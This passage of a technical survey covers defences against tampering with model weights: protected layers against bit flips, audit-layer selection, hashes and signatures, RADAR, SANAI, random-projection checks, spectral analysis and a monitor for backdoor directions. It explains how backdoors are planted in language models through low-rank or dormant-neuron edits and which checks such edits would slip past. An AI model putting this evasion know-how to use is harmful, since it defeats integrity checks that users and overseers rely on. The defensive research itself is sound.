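Experiments on robot models test protection of the most sensitive parts more directly. Gao and colleagues barred the attacker from changing chosen weights, then reran the whole search on the rest. The attacker in these tests therefore always avoids the protected weights, and the result shows how much avoiding them hinders the attack.

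The experiment began with a seven-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Its last component, the *action head*, produces the movement commands, so it is the obvious part to protect. The table gives the number of flips that pushed the commands far from their normal values.

| Protected part | Share of weights | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 3 |
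| Action head | 2.3% | 3 |
| Action head and layer 1 | 5.3% | 100 |
| Layers 0 to 5 | 20.6% | 100 |

Protecting the action head alone did not help, because three bit flips in layer 1 did as much damage. When layer 1 was protected too, the attack needed 33 times as many flips. Protecting the first six layers, with four times as many weights, brought no further gain.

Protecting layer 1 alone kept a model working in simulated tasks. The intact model completed 90% of its tasks. With layer 1 protected, it completed 80% after three flips and 60% after a hundred. Without protection, it completed none after three flips. With a random 3% of the weights protected instead of layer 1, it completed 10%. The choice of layer clearly mattered, and Gao and colleagues identified layer 1 only by running the attack.

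The same approach failed on π0, a robot model with a different design that builds up each movement over ten refinement steps. Its most damaging bits were mostly in the last layer of the component that generates movements. Gao and colleagues protected 14% of that component, but the new search found other weights where the attack worked. π0 was already harder to damage, needing about 100 bit flips, so the defender had less to gain. A list of critical layers from one architecture evidently doesn't carry over to another.

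### Choosing which layers of a language model to audit

*TensorCommitments* applies the idea to language models running on someone else's servers. A customer audits a few layers of the provider's computation by recalculating sampled numbers from the correct weights. The method chooses those layers using only the weights, without gradients.

It starts from the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$, which are the squares of the sizes $\sigma_i$ of the matrix's rank-1 pieces. In some layers a few pieces are far larger than the rest. The method fits a power law to the largest eigenvalues, and a small exponent $\alpha$ indicates this kind of lopsided layer, which in practice tends to have more influence on the output. If layer $i$ has exponent $\alpha_i$ and holds a share $P_i$ of the parameters, its score is

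$$\nu_i=\frac{\alpha_{\max}-\alpha_i}{\alpha_{\max}-\alpha_{\min}}\;P_i .$$

An optimisation step then picks the runs of consecutive layers with the highest total score that the available verifiers can afford to audit.

*TensorCommitments* evaluates its choice of layers by coverage, the share of altered layers that are audited. The test used 1,000 attacks per model, each of which added random noise to half of the layers and changed the model's output. The score improved median coverage by up to 75% over other ways of ranking layers. In a broader comparison, the complete system detected 96% of attacks on a 13-billion-parameter model.

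However, an attack that alters half of the layers is easy to detect. Three layers picked at random from 80 would include an altered one 88% of the time. The results therefore provide little evidence about edits confined to a single layer.

*TensorCommitments* also considers a provider that knows the audit policy. When the audited layers were fixed, tampering outside them always escaped detection, but only 4% of those attacks changed the output. When the customer chose layers entirely at random, 20% of attacks escaped detection, and about 11% both escaped and changed the output. So the score identifies layers where noise affects the output, but a low score doesn't ensure that a change designed for that layer would be harmless. The paper limits its result to the kind of attack it tested.

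### Whether the predictions carry over to low-rank edits

None of these studies tested its defence on a low-rank edit. *TensorCommitments* reports catching 92% of attacks that it calls "low-rank substitution", but in those a provider saves money by replacing matrices with low-rank approximations. The difference between the original matrix and its replacement usually doesn't have low rank. For instance, cutting a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix to rank 1,000 is a change of rank up to 3,096. What follows is therefore inference from the algebra and from the edits in earlier sections.

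Predicting an attacker's targets makes sense when the attacker can flip only a few bits, because each flip must then have a large effect. But a republisher or an insider can alter 22 million weights as easily as seven. A low-rank edit combines many small changes that all act on the same input direction, so none of the individual weights needs to be sensitive.

The sensitivity scores are also poorly suited to detecting backdoors. $S(p)$ estimates how much a weight affects the loss on ordinary data, which is relevant when an attacker wants the model to fail, but a backdoor is meant to leave ordinary behaviour unchanged. Bit flips seem to be a poor tool for backdoors. When Gao and colleagues tried to make flips that acted only in the presence of a trigger, the robot model's ordinary success rate also fell to zero. In contrast, the rank-1 edits that DeepSeek Flash designed created backdoors with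 hardly any loss of accuracy.

The dormant neurons that Zeng and colleagues rewrote to plant a command are an extreme case. Suppose a neuron has activation $h$ and an outgoing weight $b$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the number that $b$ feeds into. The gradient for $b$ is then $hg$, and its score is $(bhg)^2$. If the neuron stays near zero on ordinary text, $h$ is close to zero and so is the score. A sensitivity ranking therefore places some of the weights most convenient for this attacker at the bottom. A hash of the whole layer would still catch the change if the layer had been selected for checking because of its other weights, but a check of only the highest-scoring weights would miss it.

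An edit can also work in more than one layer. In Evans and Tanner's five-layer network, a change to any single layer could flip the answer, and the largest change needed was only four times the size of the smallest. DeepSeek Flash put all but one of its backdoors in the last block of the model, and Zeng and colleagues used the last MLP layer, so a defender might reasonably check the end of the network first. The edit that DeepSeek Flash made elsewhere was larger and more damaging. If that is typical, checking the last block would make an editor's task harder, much as protecting layer 1 did for the robot model.

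How a targeted check would fare depends mostly on the edit's support:

- **Refusal removal** changes every matrix that writes to the residual stream. Hashing almost any layer would reveal it, however the defender chose the layer.
- **A dense edit to one matrix** escapes if the defender hashes other layers. If the defender hashes the right one, even an 8-bit hash misses the edit only 0.4% of the time. Watching a few neurons in every layer should work too. In the SmolLM3-3B edit, which changed 99.7% of the entries in its matrix, the outgoing weights of any one neuron would almost certainly have included altered ones.
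- **A single-neuron edit** changes none of its neighbours' outgoing weights. A defender who watches 2.8% of the neurons has about a 2.8% chance of watching the right one, if the attacker's choice is unrelated to the defender's.

Honey neurons are unlikely to improve the last figure, because this attacker prefers dormant neurons for their low activation, and honey neurons are designed to activate strongly. They don't attract a ROME edit either. If the defender doubles a neuron's activation and halves its outgoing weights, the matching entry of ROME's read direction $C^{-1}k$ halves and the rest of the formula is unchanged. The edit to that neuron's column therefore shrinks by the same factor as the weights, and the relative change stays the same. A minimum-norm edit, which reads along $k$ itself, would make a larger change there. Both edits are dense and alter the honey neuron's weights anyway,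 so the defender benefits from checking those weights but not from turning the neuron into bait.

*TensorCommitments* can also miss an edit because it audits computations rather than stored weights. When the trigger is absent, a rank-1 edit's contribution $u(v\cdot x)$ can be so small that the recalculated numbers agree to within the permitted tolerance, and the audit passes. The customer then knows that this answer is sound, but not how the model will respond to the trigger.

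A defender who can check only part of a model can still use predictions about which layers are most at risk. After sampling a few entries from every matrix to catch dense edits, the defender can fully hash the last block and a new random selection of other layers at each check. Gao and colleagues offer a good way to test such a plan before relying on it, which is to assume that the attacker avoids everything on the fixed list and measure how much harm changes to the remaining weights can do. A single-neuron edit in an arbitrary layer could probably still do considerable harm.

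## Checking every weight with hashes, checksums and random projections

A check gives the same result for two models that differ only in weights it doesn't read, so only a check that reads every weight can detect every possible change.

A full check must read every weight and keep enough information about the weights to detect changes. The sum of all the weights, for example, stays the same if an attacker swaps two of them. Full checks differ mainly in how they condense the weights. This determines what changes they miss, how much trusted storage they need and how often a defender can practically run them.

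### Digests and hash trees

A *cryptographic hash function* such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a 32-byte digest, and changing a single bit of the file produces an unrelated digest. Two different files can share a digest, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256. A dense edit, a rewritten neuron and a single flipped bit are therefore equally easy to detect if the defender has a trusted digest of the original weights.

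A *hash tree* also shows where a file has changed. The defender splits the file into pages and computes a digest for each page, then a digest for each pair of page digests, and so on until only one digest, the root, remains. To find an altered page, the defender starts at the root and follows the mismatched digests down to the page. For the 605,000 pages of Llama-3.2-1B, the search takes 20 steps. The tree takes up about 39 megabytes, or 1.6% of the model's size.

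Only the root needs protection from the attacker. Anyone can check a page against it using 20 other digests from the tree (640 bytes), because a false digest would produce the wrong root. A defender who samples random pages can therefore keep one trusted digest instead of 605,000.

Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, made face-recognition networks accept an impostor by changing 1% of the weights in one layer. They suggest regular hashing of the model file as a straightforward defence, but warn against weak hash functions such as MD5 and SHA-1, for which an attacker might find altered weights with the same digest as the originals. The known attacks on these functions require the attacker to prepare both files, so they don't work against a file that somebody else has already published. The main danger is therefore a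 publisher or insider who prepares both versions, and using SHA-256 prevents this.

### Signatures and what they prove

A republisher who replaces a model can often replace the digest on the same web page too. A *digital signature* guards against this. The publisher signs the digest with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's owner signed exactly that digest.

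*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for signing models. A single signature covers a list of digests, one for each file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens). Each entry pairs a file's path with its digest (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*), so a mismatch points to a particular file.

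NVIDIA uses this format for every model in its NGC Catalog. According to NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification*, its software for running models automatically checks the checksums of downloaded files, but users have to verify the signature themselves. Users who skip that step can still detect a damaged download from the checksums, but they can't confirm who published the file.

A valid signature proves only that the file is the one the key's owner signed. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, so the signature would also cover any change an insider had made earlier. The signature format also accepts self-signed certificates and bare keys, so a republisher can alter a model and sign it with a new key. Users therefore need to know whose signature to expect.

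In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA advised organisations to "establish provenance before behavior", as Help Net Security reports. In their paper, they recommend confirming a model's signature before testing the model, because tests can show how a file behaves but can't identify it. They also recommend recording the integrity of an unsigned model as an open risk. Checking the signature first makes sense for the backdoors described earlier, since a tester is unlikely to try the right trigger by chance.

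### RADAR's two-bit signatures

Li and colleagues reduced RADAR's overhead below that of an ordinary checksum by exploiting bit-flip attackers' tendency to target a weight's top bit. They simulated 100 attacks on each of two image classifiers, with ten flips per attack. All 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 and 913 of the 1,000 in ResNet-18 changed the top bit of an 8-bit weight.

RADAR divides each layer's weights into groups of, for example, 512. It adds up the weights in a group to get a sum $M$ and keeps only two bits of it (a "signature" in a different sense from the publisher's):

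$$S_A=\lfloor M/256\rfloor \bmod 2,\qquad S_B=\lfloor M/128\rfloor \bmod 2 .$$

The brackets mean rounding down. Each top-bit flip moves $M$ by 128, so an odd number of flips always changes $S_B$. Two flips in the same direction move $M$ by 256, which changes $S_A$, but two flips in opposite directions cancel out and leave the signature unchanged.

Li and colleagues use two secrets to stop an attacker from arranging such a cancellation. *Masking* uses a secret key to decide which weights to add and which to subtract. *Interleaving* builds each group from weights that lie far apart in the layer, so the attacker doesn't know which weights share a group. In a test on ResNet-20, the attacker added ten flips to cancel the first ten. Detection fell sharply without interleaving but stayed close to its usual level with it.

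For ResNet-18, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 bit flips. It added 1.8% to inference time and needed 5.6 kilobytes of secure storage, compared with almost 10% and 36.4 kilobytes for the standard checksum.

The saving makes RADAR less sensitive to small changes. Flipping a weight's second-highest bit moves $M$ by 64, which changes the signature only about half the time. Li and colleagues found that an attacker restricted to those bits needed about 30 flips to do as much damage as ten top-bit flips, and they add a third signature bit to catch these flips. If an attacker changes one weight by a single step, the two-bit signature has about a 1 in 128 chance of changing, so RADAR would usually miss the change even though it reads every weight.

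### A dense edit under RADAR

Li and colleagues did not test RADAR on a low-rank edit, but an idealised calculation shows roughly what would happen with the dense rank-1 edit to SmolLM3-3B. That edit had a relative size of 0.54% in a matrix of 22.5 million weights. If the defender stores the matrix as 8-bit integers and the largest weight is four times the root-mean-square weight, each of the 127 steps from zero to the largest weight is 4/127, or 3.1%, of the root-mean-square weight.

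Suppose also that the edit moves every weight up or down by the same amount, 0.54% of the root-mean-square weight. Rounding wipes out most of these changes, because a stored integer changes only when its weight crosses a rounding boundary. About 0.54/3.1, or 17%, of the weights do so, and each of their integers moves by one step.

In a group of 512 weights, about 87 integers change. Some go up and others down, so the changes mostly cancel, and $M$ moves by only 7.4 on average. The signature changes if $M$ crosses a multiple of 128, which has a probability of about 7.4/128, or 6%. RADAR would miss the change in most groups, but the matrix has about 44,000 groups, so about 2,500 of them would raise an alarm, and the chance that none would is negligible.

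RADAR's repair method would work badly here. It sets every weight in a flagged group to zero. This is reasonable for a few bit flips, because they turn small weights into very large ones and zero is usually closer to the original value. Ten flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.8% to 0.2%, and zeroing the flagged groups raised it to 60.7%, or to 66.3% with groups of 128 weights.

After the dense edit, the same repair would zero about 6% of the matrix and leave 94% of the edit in place, so the backdoor would keep most of its strength. Zeroing those weights would also change the matrix by about 24% in relative size, some 45 times as much as the edit did. A defender who sees thousands of alarms should reload a clean copy instead.

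### Error correction inside the weights

*SANAI* can restore the original bits instead of zeroing them. It first measures how much bit flips in each layer reduce the model's accuracy. In the most sensitive layers, which hold roughly 10% to 40% of the weights in most tests, it protects the top three to five bits of each 8-bit weight. It hides the error-correcting data, called *parity*, in the low-order bits of less sensitive layers, so the model needs no extra storage. A secret key controls how it hides and reads the parity.

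In the version for language models, each block of the code covers the top four bits of 12 weights and can correct up to 12 wrong bits. An attack that flips only sign bits causes at most one error per weight, or 12 per block, so the code can correct them all, however many bits the attack flips across the model. In one test, an attacker flipped 1.17 million sign bits in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the code restored the protected weights exactly.

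The code can repair only the weights it covers. In another test, an attacker made 500 flips in a ResNet-18 model with 10% of its weights protected. The code repaired every protected block, but accuracy stayed at 1.5% because the unprotected weights were still corrupted.

This kind of repair works poorly against dense edits. A one-step change to a weight usually affects only low-order bits, which the code doesn't protect. When the change does reach the protected bits, the repair can increase the error. If an edit moves a weight from 15 (00001111) to 16 (00010000), the code restores the top four bits to 0000 and leaves the bottom four at 0000. The result is 0, which is 15 steps from the original instead of one.

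*SANAI* also describes a hardware checker that inspects all the weights as they travel from memory to the processor. It detects any single flipped bit in a block of 16 weights, including low-order bits. In a small test processor, it increased the chip area by 0.41% and caused no delay. The checker raises an alarm, but software has to make the repair.

### Random projections

Another simple checksum stores the sum of each row of a matrix. A rank-1 change $uv^\top$ moves these sums by $u$ times the sum of the entries of $v$, so they stay the same if the entries of $v$ add up to zero. Storing the column sums as well doesn't solve the problem. Ji, Mascagni and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, give an example in which a memory fault swaps two columns:

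$$\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&6\end{pmatrix}\;\to\;\begin{pmatrix}6&5\\6&7\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Delta=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row and column sum stays the same, although every entry has changed. The difference between the two matrices has rank one.

The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds proposed a better method in 1977, originally for checking matrix multiplication. It replaces the plain sum with a random combination. To check stored weights this way, the defender chooses a secret random vector $r$, calculates $Wr$ from a trusted copy, and stores the result. Later, the defender multiplies the current matrix by $r$ and compares. If the matrix has changed by $\Delta$, the two results differ by $\Delta r$. For a rank-1 change, this is

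$$\Delta r = u\,(v\cdot r),$$

which is zero only if $r$ is exactly perpendicular to the read direction $v$. A random vector almost never is, and an attacker who doesn't know $r$ can't choose $v$ to make it so. Low rank therefore offers no cover.

With $r=(3,1,4,2)$, the three 4 by 4 changes from the first section give these differences:

| Change | Rank | Weights altered | $\Delta r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
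| Dense, $D$ | 1 | 16 of 16 | $(8,16,16,32)$ |
| Single row, $R$ | 1 | 4 of 16 | $(0,40,0,0)$ |
| Scattered, $S$ | 4 | 4 of 16 | $(20,15,10,5)$ |

The check detects all three. It also shows which rows have changed, because any row with a non-zero difference must contain an altered weight.

Low rank can even help the defender undo a change. Suppose the defender has also stored $q^\top W$ for a second secret vector $q$, and so can calculate $q^\top\Delta$. If $\Delta$ has rank one, then

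$$\Delta=\frac{(\Delta r)(q^\top\Delta)}{q^\top\Delta r},$$

because the top of the fraction is $uv^\top$ multiplied by $(v\cdot r)(q\cdot u)$, and the bottom is that same number. For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, two stored vectors with a total of 24,576 numbers are enough to find the change and subtract it, without a copy of the 151 million weights. The formula gives a wrong answer for a change of higher rank, so the defender should test the repaired matrix against a third projection. Rounding also makes the recovery approximate. Reloading a clean copy is better if the defender has one.

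### Exact and rounded arithmetic

How often a projection misses a change depends on the arithmetic. The safest option is to treat the bits of each stored weight as a whole number and calculate modulo a prime $p$, keeping only the remainder after dividing by $p$. The defender picks each entry of $r$ at random from 0 to $p-1$. Suppose a row contains an altered weight. Only one of the $p$ possible values for the entry of $r$ that multiplies this weight makes the row's difference zero, whatever the other entries are. The chance of missing the change is therefore at most $1/p$.

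*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) uses the prime $p = 2^{24}-3$, which makes the chance of missing a change about one in 16.8 million. A second independent vector reduces it to about one in 280 trillion. The check works for any stored number format, as long as $p$ is larger than the largest integer its bits can represent.

Freivalds' original method uses a random vector of zeros and ones, which can miss a change up to half the time, so it takes 24 repetitions to match the miss rate of a single vector of random numbers modulo $2^{24}-3$. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) describes a variant that generates the whole vector from one random number $x$, as $1, x, x^2$ and so on. This needs less randomness but makes a miss more likely. With 12,288 columns and the same prime, the chance of a miss is at most about 0.07%.

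With floating-point numbers, the format that models normally calculate in, a vector of normally distributed random numbers is a natural choice. Ji and colleagues prove that it would miss a change with probability zero if the arithmetic were exact. Real processors round their results, so the defender has to ignore differences below some tolerance $\epsilon$. If a row of $\Delta$ has length $\sigma$, its difference stays within the tolerance with probability

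$$2\,\Phi(\epsilon/\sigma)-1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. When $\sigma$ is ten times the tolerance, this is 8%.

Rank does matter slightly here. For a rank-1 change, every entry of $\Delta r$ is a multiple of the same random number, $v\cdot r$, so if that number is close to zero, all the differences are small together. This is less likely with a higher-rank change. Using several random vectors removes most of the rank-1 change's advantage. In the example above, four vectors would cut the 8% to 0.004%.

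More vectors don't help when the change is too small. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) tested a check of this kind on three processors by corrupting one number in a matrix product. With 20 random vectors, the check never detected errors of half the tolerance or less. It detected 60% to 82% of errors equal to the tolerance and all errors of at least 1.5 times the tolerance.

In 32-bit arithmetic, the dense edit to SmolLM3-3B would be well outside this dead zone. For matrices with 16,384 rows and columns, the measurements in *Kernel Contracts* imply a typical rounding error of about two parts in a million. An edit with a relative size of 0.54% typically moves the projection by about 0.54%, which is thousands of times the rounding error. In bfloat16, a single rounding can introduce an error of up to 0.4%, so the edit could be hard to distinguish from rounding. A defender whose weights should match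 the reference bit for bit can avoid the problem by using whole-number arithmetic.

### Checking the computation during use

A stored projection can also check a model's calculations as it runs. Tramèr and Boneh use an *enclave*, a protected part of a processor that the rest of the computer can't interfere with. Because enclaves are slow, their enclave sends each large multiplication to an ordinary graphics processor and checks the answer with the stored projection.

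The enclave holds a secret random vector $s$ and, from a trusted copy, the product $s^\top W$. When the graphics processor returns $y$ as the result of $Wx$, the enclave tests whether

$$s\cdot y=(s^\top W)\cdot x .$$

For a square matrix with 12,288 rows, the test takes 24,576 multiplications instead of 151 million. The stored vectors for VGG16, an image classifier, take up 36 megabytes, compared with 550 megabytes for its weights. Across several image classifiers, this arrangement processed 6 to 20 times as many images per second as running the whole network in the enclave. It required converting weights and inputs to whole numbers, which lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

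The enclave has to calculate $s^\top W$ in advance, because a verifier who starts from $W$ each time does as much work as calculating $Wx$ directly (*Maverick*, 2026). Calculating it in advance also matters for security. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) describes checksums for the matrix multiplications in language models that compare a sum over the outputs with the value expected from the inputs and the weights. If the expected value comes from the weights in memory, an altered weight affects both sides equally, so the comparison detects faulty arithmetic but not tampering.

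A customer who has only a digest of a secret model can't run this check. *Seal, Then Sample* notes that calculating a projection requires the weights themselves, authenticated pieces of them, or another kind of proof.

As with the audits in *TensorCommitments*, checking a calculation is a weaker test of the weights than calculating $Wr$. After a rank-1 change $uv^\top$, the two sides of the enclave's test differ by $(s\cdot u)(v\cdot x)$, so the test passes whenever the input $x$ is orthogonal to the read direction $v$.

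### Choosing a reference

The table compares references for the edited matrix in SmolLM3-3B, which takes up 45 megabytes at two bytes per weight. The sizes are calculated, and the figure for RADAR assumes 8-bit integer weights.

| Reference | Size | Changes it can miss | Locates the change to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete copy | 45 MB | None | A weight |
| SHA-256 digest of each page | 352 KB | None in practice | A page |
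| One SHA-256 digest | 32 bytes | None in practice | Nothing smaller than the matrix |
| RADAR, groups of 512 | 11 KB | Many small or cancelling changes | A group |
| One projection modulo $2^{24}-3$ | 6 KB | Any given change, with a chance of 1 in 16.8 million | A row |

The projection needs less storage than RADAR and is far more reliable. RADAR's advantage is that it only adds and subtracts, which suits a very simple processor. A digest is the smallest reference and doesn't depend on a secret. But graphics processors are built to multiply matrices, so a projection is a better fit for weights already in their memory.

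### The file and the copy in memory

Google (2025) introduced a model-signing library and promised that users could verify that the model an application uses is exactly the one its developers created. However, a signature verifies only the file, and only at the time of the check. If the software verifies a file and then opens it again to load the model, an attacker could replace the file in between. To prevent this, the software can read the file once, compute the digest from those bytes and load the same bytes.

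Loading often changes the data as well. The software may convert the weights to another number format, rearrange the matrices or split them across several processors, and the publisher's digest will not match the result. The defender can load a verified file on a trusted machine, apply the same conversion, and compute new digests or projections from the converted weights. The next section covers copies whose weights legitimately differ from the reference. Dumford and Scheirer mention a harder case, networks that make small random changes to their own weights while running. A digest of those weights would never match, so the defender has to check the fixed weights before the random changes are applied.

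To catch later bit flips, the defender has to keep checking the copy in memory. A projection check multiplies each matrix by one vector, which is about as much work as generating one token with a dense model. A graphics processor that reads three terabytes a second could read SmolLM3-3B's 6.2 gigabytes in about two milliseconds. If the arithmetic keeps pace with the reading, running the check every second would take about 0.2% of the processor's time. For a mixture-of-experts model, the check would take more work than generating a token, because it has to read every expert while a token uses only a few.

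Li and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an attacker can alter weights at run time to evade periodic checks. To prevent this, a defense must check weights or calculations every time the model uses them. RADAR does this as weights enter the processor's cache, and the hardware checker in *SANAI* does it on the path from memory.

Checking every multiplication adds proportionally less time as the matrices get larger. In the *Kernel Contracts* tests on an NVIDIA H100, checking a 32-bit product with ten random vectors added 185% to the time for matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, 8% for 4,096 and 0.5% for 32,768. In bfloat16, the check added 2.7% at the largest size. These figures are for products of two large matrices. When a model generates text for a single user, it multiplies each matrix by only one vector at a time, and the check saves work only if the defender has precomputed a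 projection.

Dumford and Scheirer warn that an attacker who controls the operating system can keep a clean copy of the model and redirect the hash function to it, while the application runs the altered one. A stronger hash function or more frequent checks would not help against this. The defender has to run the check somewhere the attacker doesn't control, such as in an enclave or in hardware that reads the weights on their way to the processor.

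## Comparing a model with a related version that is not identical

A hash can confirm only that two files are identical, and many legitimate copies of a model differ from the original in almost every byte. Someone may have *quantised* the weights (rounded them to a format with fewer bits), fine-tuned them, or merged an adapter into them. The hash of such a copy won't match the publisher's, whether or not the copy contains a backdoor.

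The defender can sometimes repeat the conversion on a trusted original and check that the result matches the copy exactly. But some conversion tools use sample data to decide how to round, and small differences in software or hardware can change the result. If the conversion can't be reproduced exactly, the defender has to subtract the original weights from the copy's and judge whether the declared conversion accounts for all of the difference.

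Comparing a model with its original requires the right original, and the model's description may name the wrong one. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* describes a tool that compares the weights of two models to check whether they share an origin. In Cisco's test on 111 pairs of models, it classified 96.4% correctly and recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantised relative. But a tool that recognises a model after fine-tuning has to ignore small changes. One of its signals is the cosine similarity of corresponding weights, which is 1 for identical matrices and close to 0 for independently trained ones. An edit with a relative size of 0.54% lowers the similarity of the edited matrix to about 0.99999. The tool can therefore help a defender choose a reference copy, but it can't rule out tampering.

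### Singular values

A defender can split a change $\Delta$ into perpendicular rank-1 pieces $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, just as low-rank compression, described earlier, splits a weight matrix. If the vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ have length one, the sizes $\sigma_i$ are the matrix's *singular values*, and the list of them from largest to smallest is its *spectrum*. Their squares add up to the squared Frobenius norm. A rank-1 change therefore has one nonzero singular value, equal to its Frobenius norm, while a higher-rank change with the same norm has several, each smaller than that norm.

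The three 4 by 4 changes from the first section all have a Frobenius norm of 10:

| Change | Rank | Weights altered | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, $D$ | 1 | 16 of 16 | 10, 0, 0, 0 |
| Single row, $R$ | 1 | 4 of 16 | 10, 0, 0, 0 |
| Scattered, $S$ | 4 | 4 of 16 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |

$D$ and $R$ have the same singular values, although $D$ alters four times as many weights. A check based on singular values depends on the size and rank of a change, not on which weights it alters. Low rank now helps the defender, because it concentrates the whole change in one singular value.

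### A small edit in a rounded copy

The dense rank-1 edit to SmolLM3-3B shows how much this can help. The edited matrix has 2,048 rows and 11,008 columns. If $s$ is the root-mean-square size of its weights, its Frobenius norm is

$$s\sqrt{2048\times 11008}\approx 4748\,s .$$

The edit has a relative size of 0.54%, so its one singular value is about $26s$.

A defender without the original would have to find this value in the edited matrix itself. Even a matrix of independent random numbers with spread $s$ has a largest singular value of about $s(\sqrt{2048}+\sqrt{11008})$, or $150s$. *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations of large rectangular random matrices* (2011) proves that a rank-1 addition to a large random matrix becomes visible at a sharp threshold. Below the threshold, the largest singular value stays where the random numbers alone would put it. For independent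 entries, the threshold is

$$s\,(2048\times 11008)^{1/4}\approx 69\,s ,$$

so an edit of $26s$ would leave no visible mark. Trained weights are not random, but their spectra usually contain some very large values of their own, which don't make a small edit any easier to find.

Suppose the defender has the original, and the copy holds the edited weights rounded to 8-bit integers. As in the RADAR calculation, let the largest weight be $4s$, so that each of the 127 steps from zero is $0.031s$. Subtracting the original leaves the edit plus the rounding errors. These errors lie anywhere within half a step of zero, so their root-mean-square size is the step divided by $\sqrt{12}$, or $0.0091s$. The edit's entries have a root-mean-square size of $0.0054s$, so they are typically smaller than the rounding errors.

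But the threshold shrinks in proportion to the background noise. The table also includes figures for 4-bit rounding, which has seven steps from zero to the largest weight.

| | Edited weights alone | Difference, 8-bit copy | Difference, 4-bit copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the background | $s$ | $0.0091s$ | $0.16s$ |
| Largest singular value of the background | $150s$ | $1.4s$ | $25s$ |
| Detection threshold | $69s$ | $0.6s$ | $11s$ |
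| Singular value of the edit | $26s$ | $26s$ | $26s$ |
| Edit divided by threshold | 0.4 | 41 | 2.3 |

In the 8-bit copy, the edit is about 40 times the threshold and 19 times the largest value that rounding alone would produce. The edit would show even in the 4-bit copy, because the theory predicts a largest singular value of about $32s$ with the edit and $25s$ without it.

The edit stands out because its 22.5 million small changes all follow one pattern. A defender who knew the edit's directions $u$ and $v$ could calculate $u^\top(\text{difference})\,v$. The edit's contributions would add up to $26s$, while the rounding errors would mostly cancel and leave about $0.009s$. In reality the defender doesn't know these directions and has to search every direction for the largest value. Some direction always matches the rounding errors by chance, which raises the background to $1.4s$.

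The same search works on part of the matrix. Suppose the defender reads 64 random rows, about 3% of the total. If the edit is spread evenly over the rows, the edit's singular value in that sample is about $4.5s$, compared with $1.0s$ for rounding noise. A partial check can therefore find a small dense edit in a copy whose entries all differ from the original. The check would probably miss an edit confined to one row, because that row is unlikely to be in the sample.

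### Choosing a tolerance

A defender can detect large changes without computing a spectrum, by checking whether any weight has moved further than rounding allows. Rounding to the nearest step moves a weight by at most half a step, whereas flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight moves it by 128 steps. A rewritten neuron will usually also have many weights far outside the half-step limit. If the defender knows the exact rounding grid, this check can even detect the dense edit, which pushes about 17% of the weights past the limit.

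The spectrum becomes useful when the defender can't set such a strict limit. Some quantisation tools deliberately round a weight the "wrong" way to offset errors elsewhere in the matrix. A defender who allows for this by accepting differences of a full step would also accept most or all of the dense edit. The errors from these tools may not be independent, so the calculated background of $1.4s$ may be too low. It is safer to quantise a trusted original with the same kind of tool, using several sets of sample data, and record the largest singular value that conversion alone produces in each matrix.

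### Monitoring what fine-tuning added

Fine-tuned copies are harder to judge because the difference between their weights and the original model's includes intended changes as well as rounding. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for backdoors in the strongest directions of that difference.

A backdoor might be concentrated in a few directions of the weight difference because of how training changes a matrix. When training adjusts a matrix to improve the response to one input vector $v$, each step adds some column vector times $v^\top$. If $v$ stays the same throughout, the total change also has this form, so it has rank one. Many training examples that share a trigger may have similar internal vectors, and if so, their combined change should be close to low rank.

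Zhong and Raghunathan subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and take the top 20 write directions from the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix in each layer. As the model runs, they measure the cosine similarity between each token's internal vector and each direction. They use ordinary conversations to set a normal range for each direction. If an input produces a similarity outside any of these ranges, the monitor flags the input and then widens that range.

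If the conversations are independent and similar in kind, a new one has at most a $2/n$ chance of being the highest or lowest of $n$ on a given direction. With $t$ directions, the false alarm rate is at most about $2t/n$, a bound that falls as the monitor processes more ordinary text.

The main experiments covered nine kinds of backdoored model, all of which complied with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. The backdoors came from adapters, full fine-tuning or corrupted reinforcement learning. For eight of the nine, the monitor flagged 93% to 100% of triggered conversations by the end of the model's answer. It falsely flagged 0.2% to 0.7% of ordinary conversations and at most 0.4% of questions from the MMLU benchmark.

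In the ninth case, the monitor flagged only 67% of prompts, and only 27% before the model began to answer. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to trigger words, including "2024" and "OpenAI", that also occur in ordinary conversations. When they retrained the backdoor with rare trigger words, the monitor flagged 53% of prompts before the answer but still only 70% by the end, so common words seem to explain only part of the failure.

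The directions matter more than the amount of change. For comparison, Zhong and Raghunathan measured only how far apart the two models' internal vectors were. On the five models with corrupted reinforcement learning, this simpler test caught between 12% and 97% of triggered prompts at a false alarm rate of 2%, while the monitor caught at least 98.7%. The simpler test couldn't distinguish the effects of the backdoor from those of safety training, which also moved the vectors a long way.

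Access to the base model also made a large difference. When Zhong and Raghunathan took the directions from the fine-tuned weights alone, the monitor still caught every triggered prompt for two of these five models. For another, it caught 7%, which is no better than chance because it also flagged about 10% of ordinary conversations. The threshold calculation predicts this kind of uneven result, since without subtraction only a large change stands out from the original weights.

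The monitor detects a backdoor when somebody uses it, which may be long after the model is deployed. Zhong and Raghunathan also searched for suspicious behaviour in advance by examining the conversations that produced the most extreme values. That search can reveal a backdoor only if its trigger occurs in those conversations.

### Turning a difference into words

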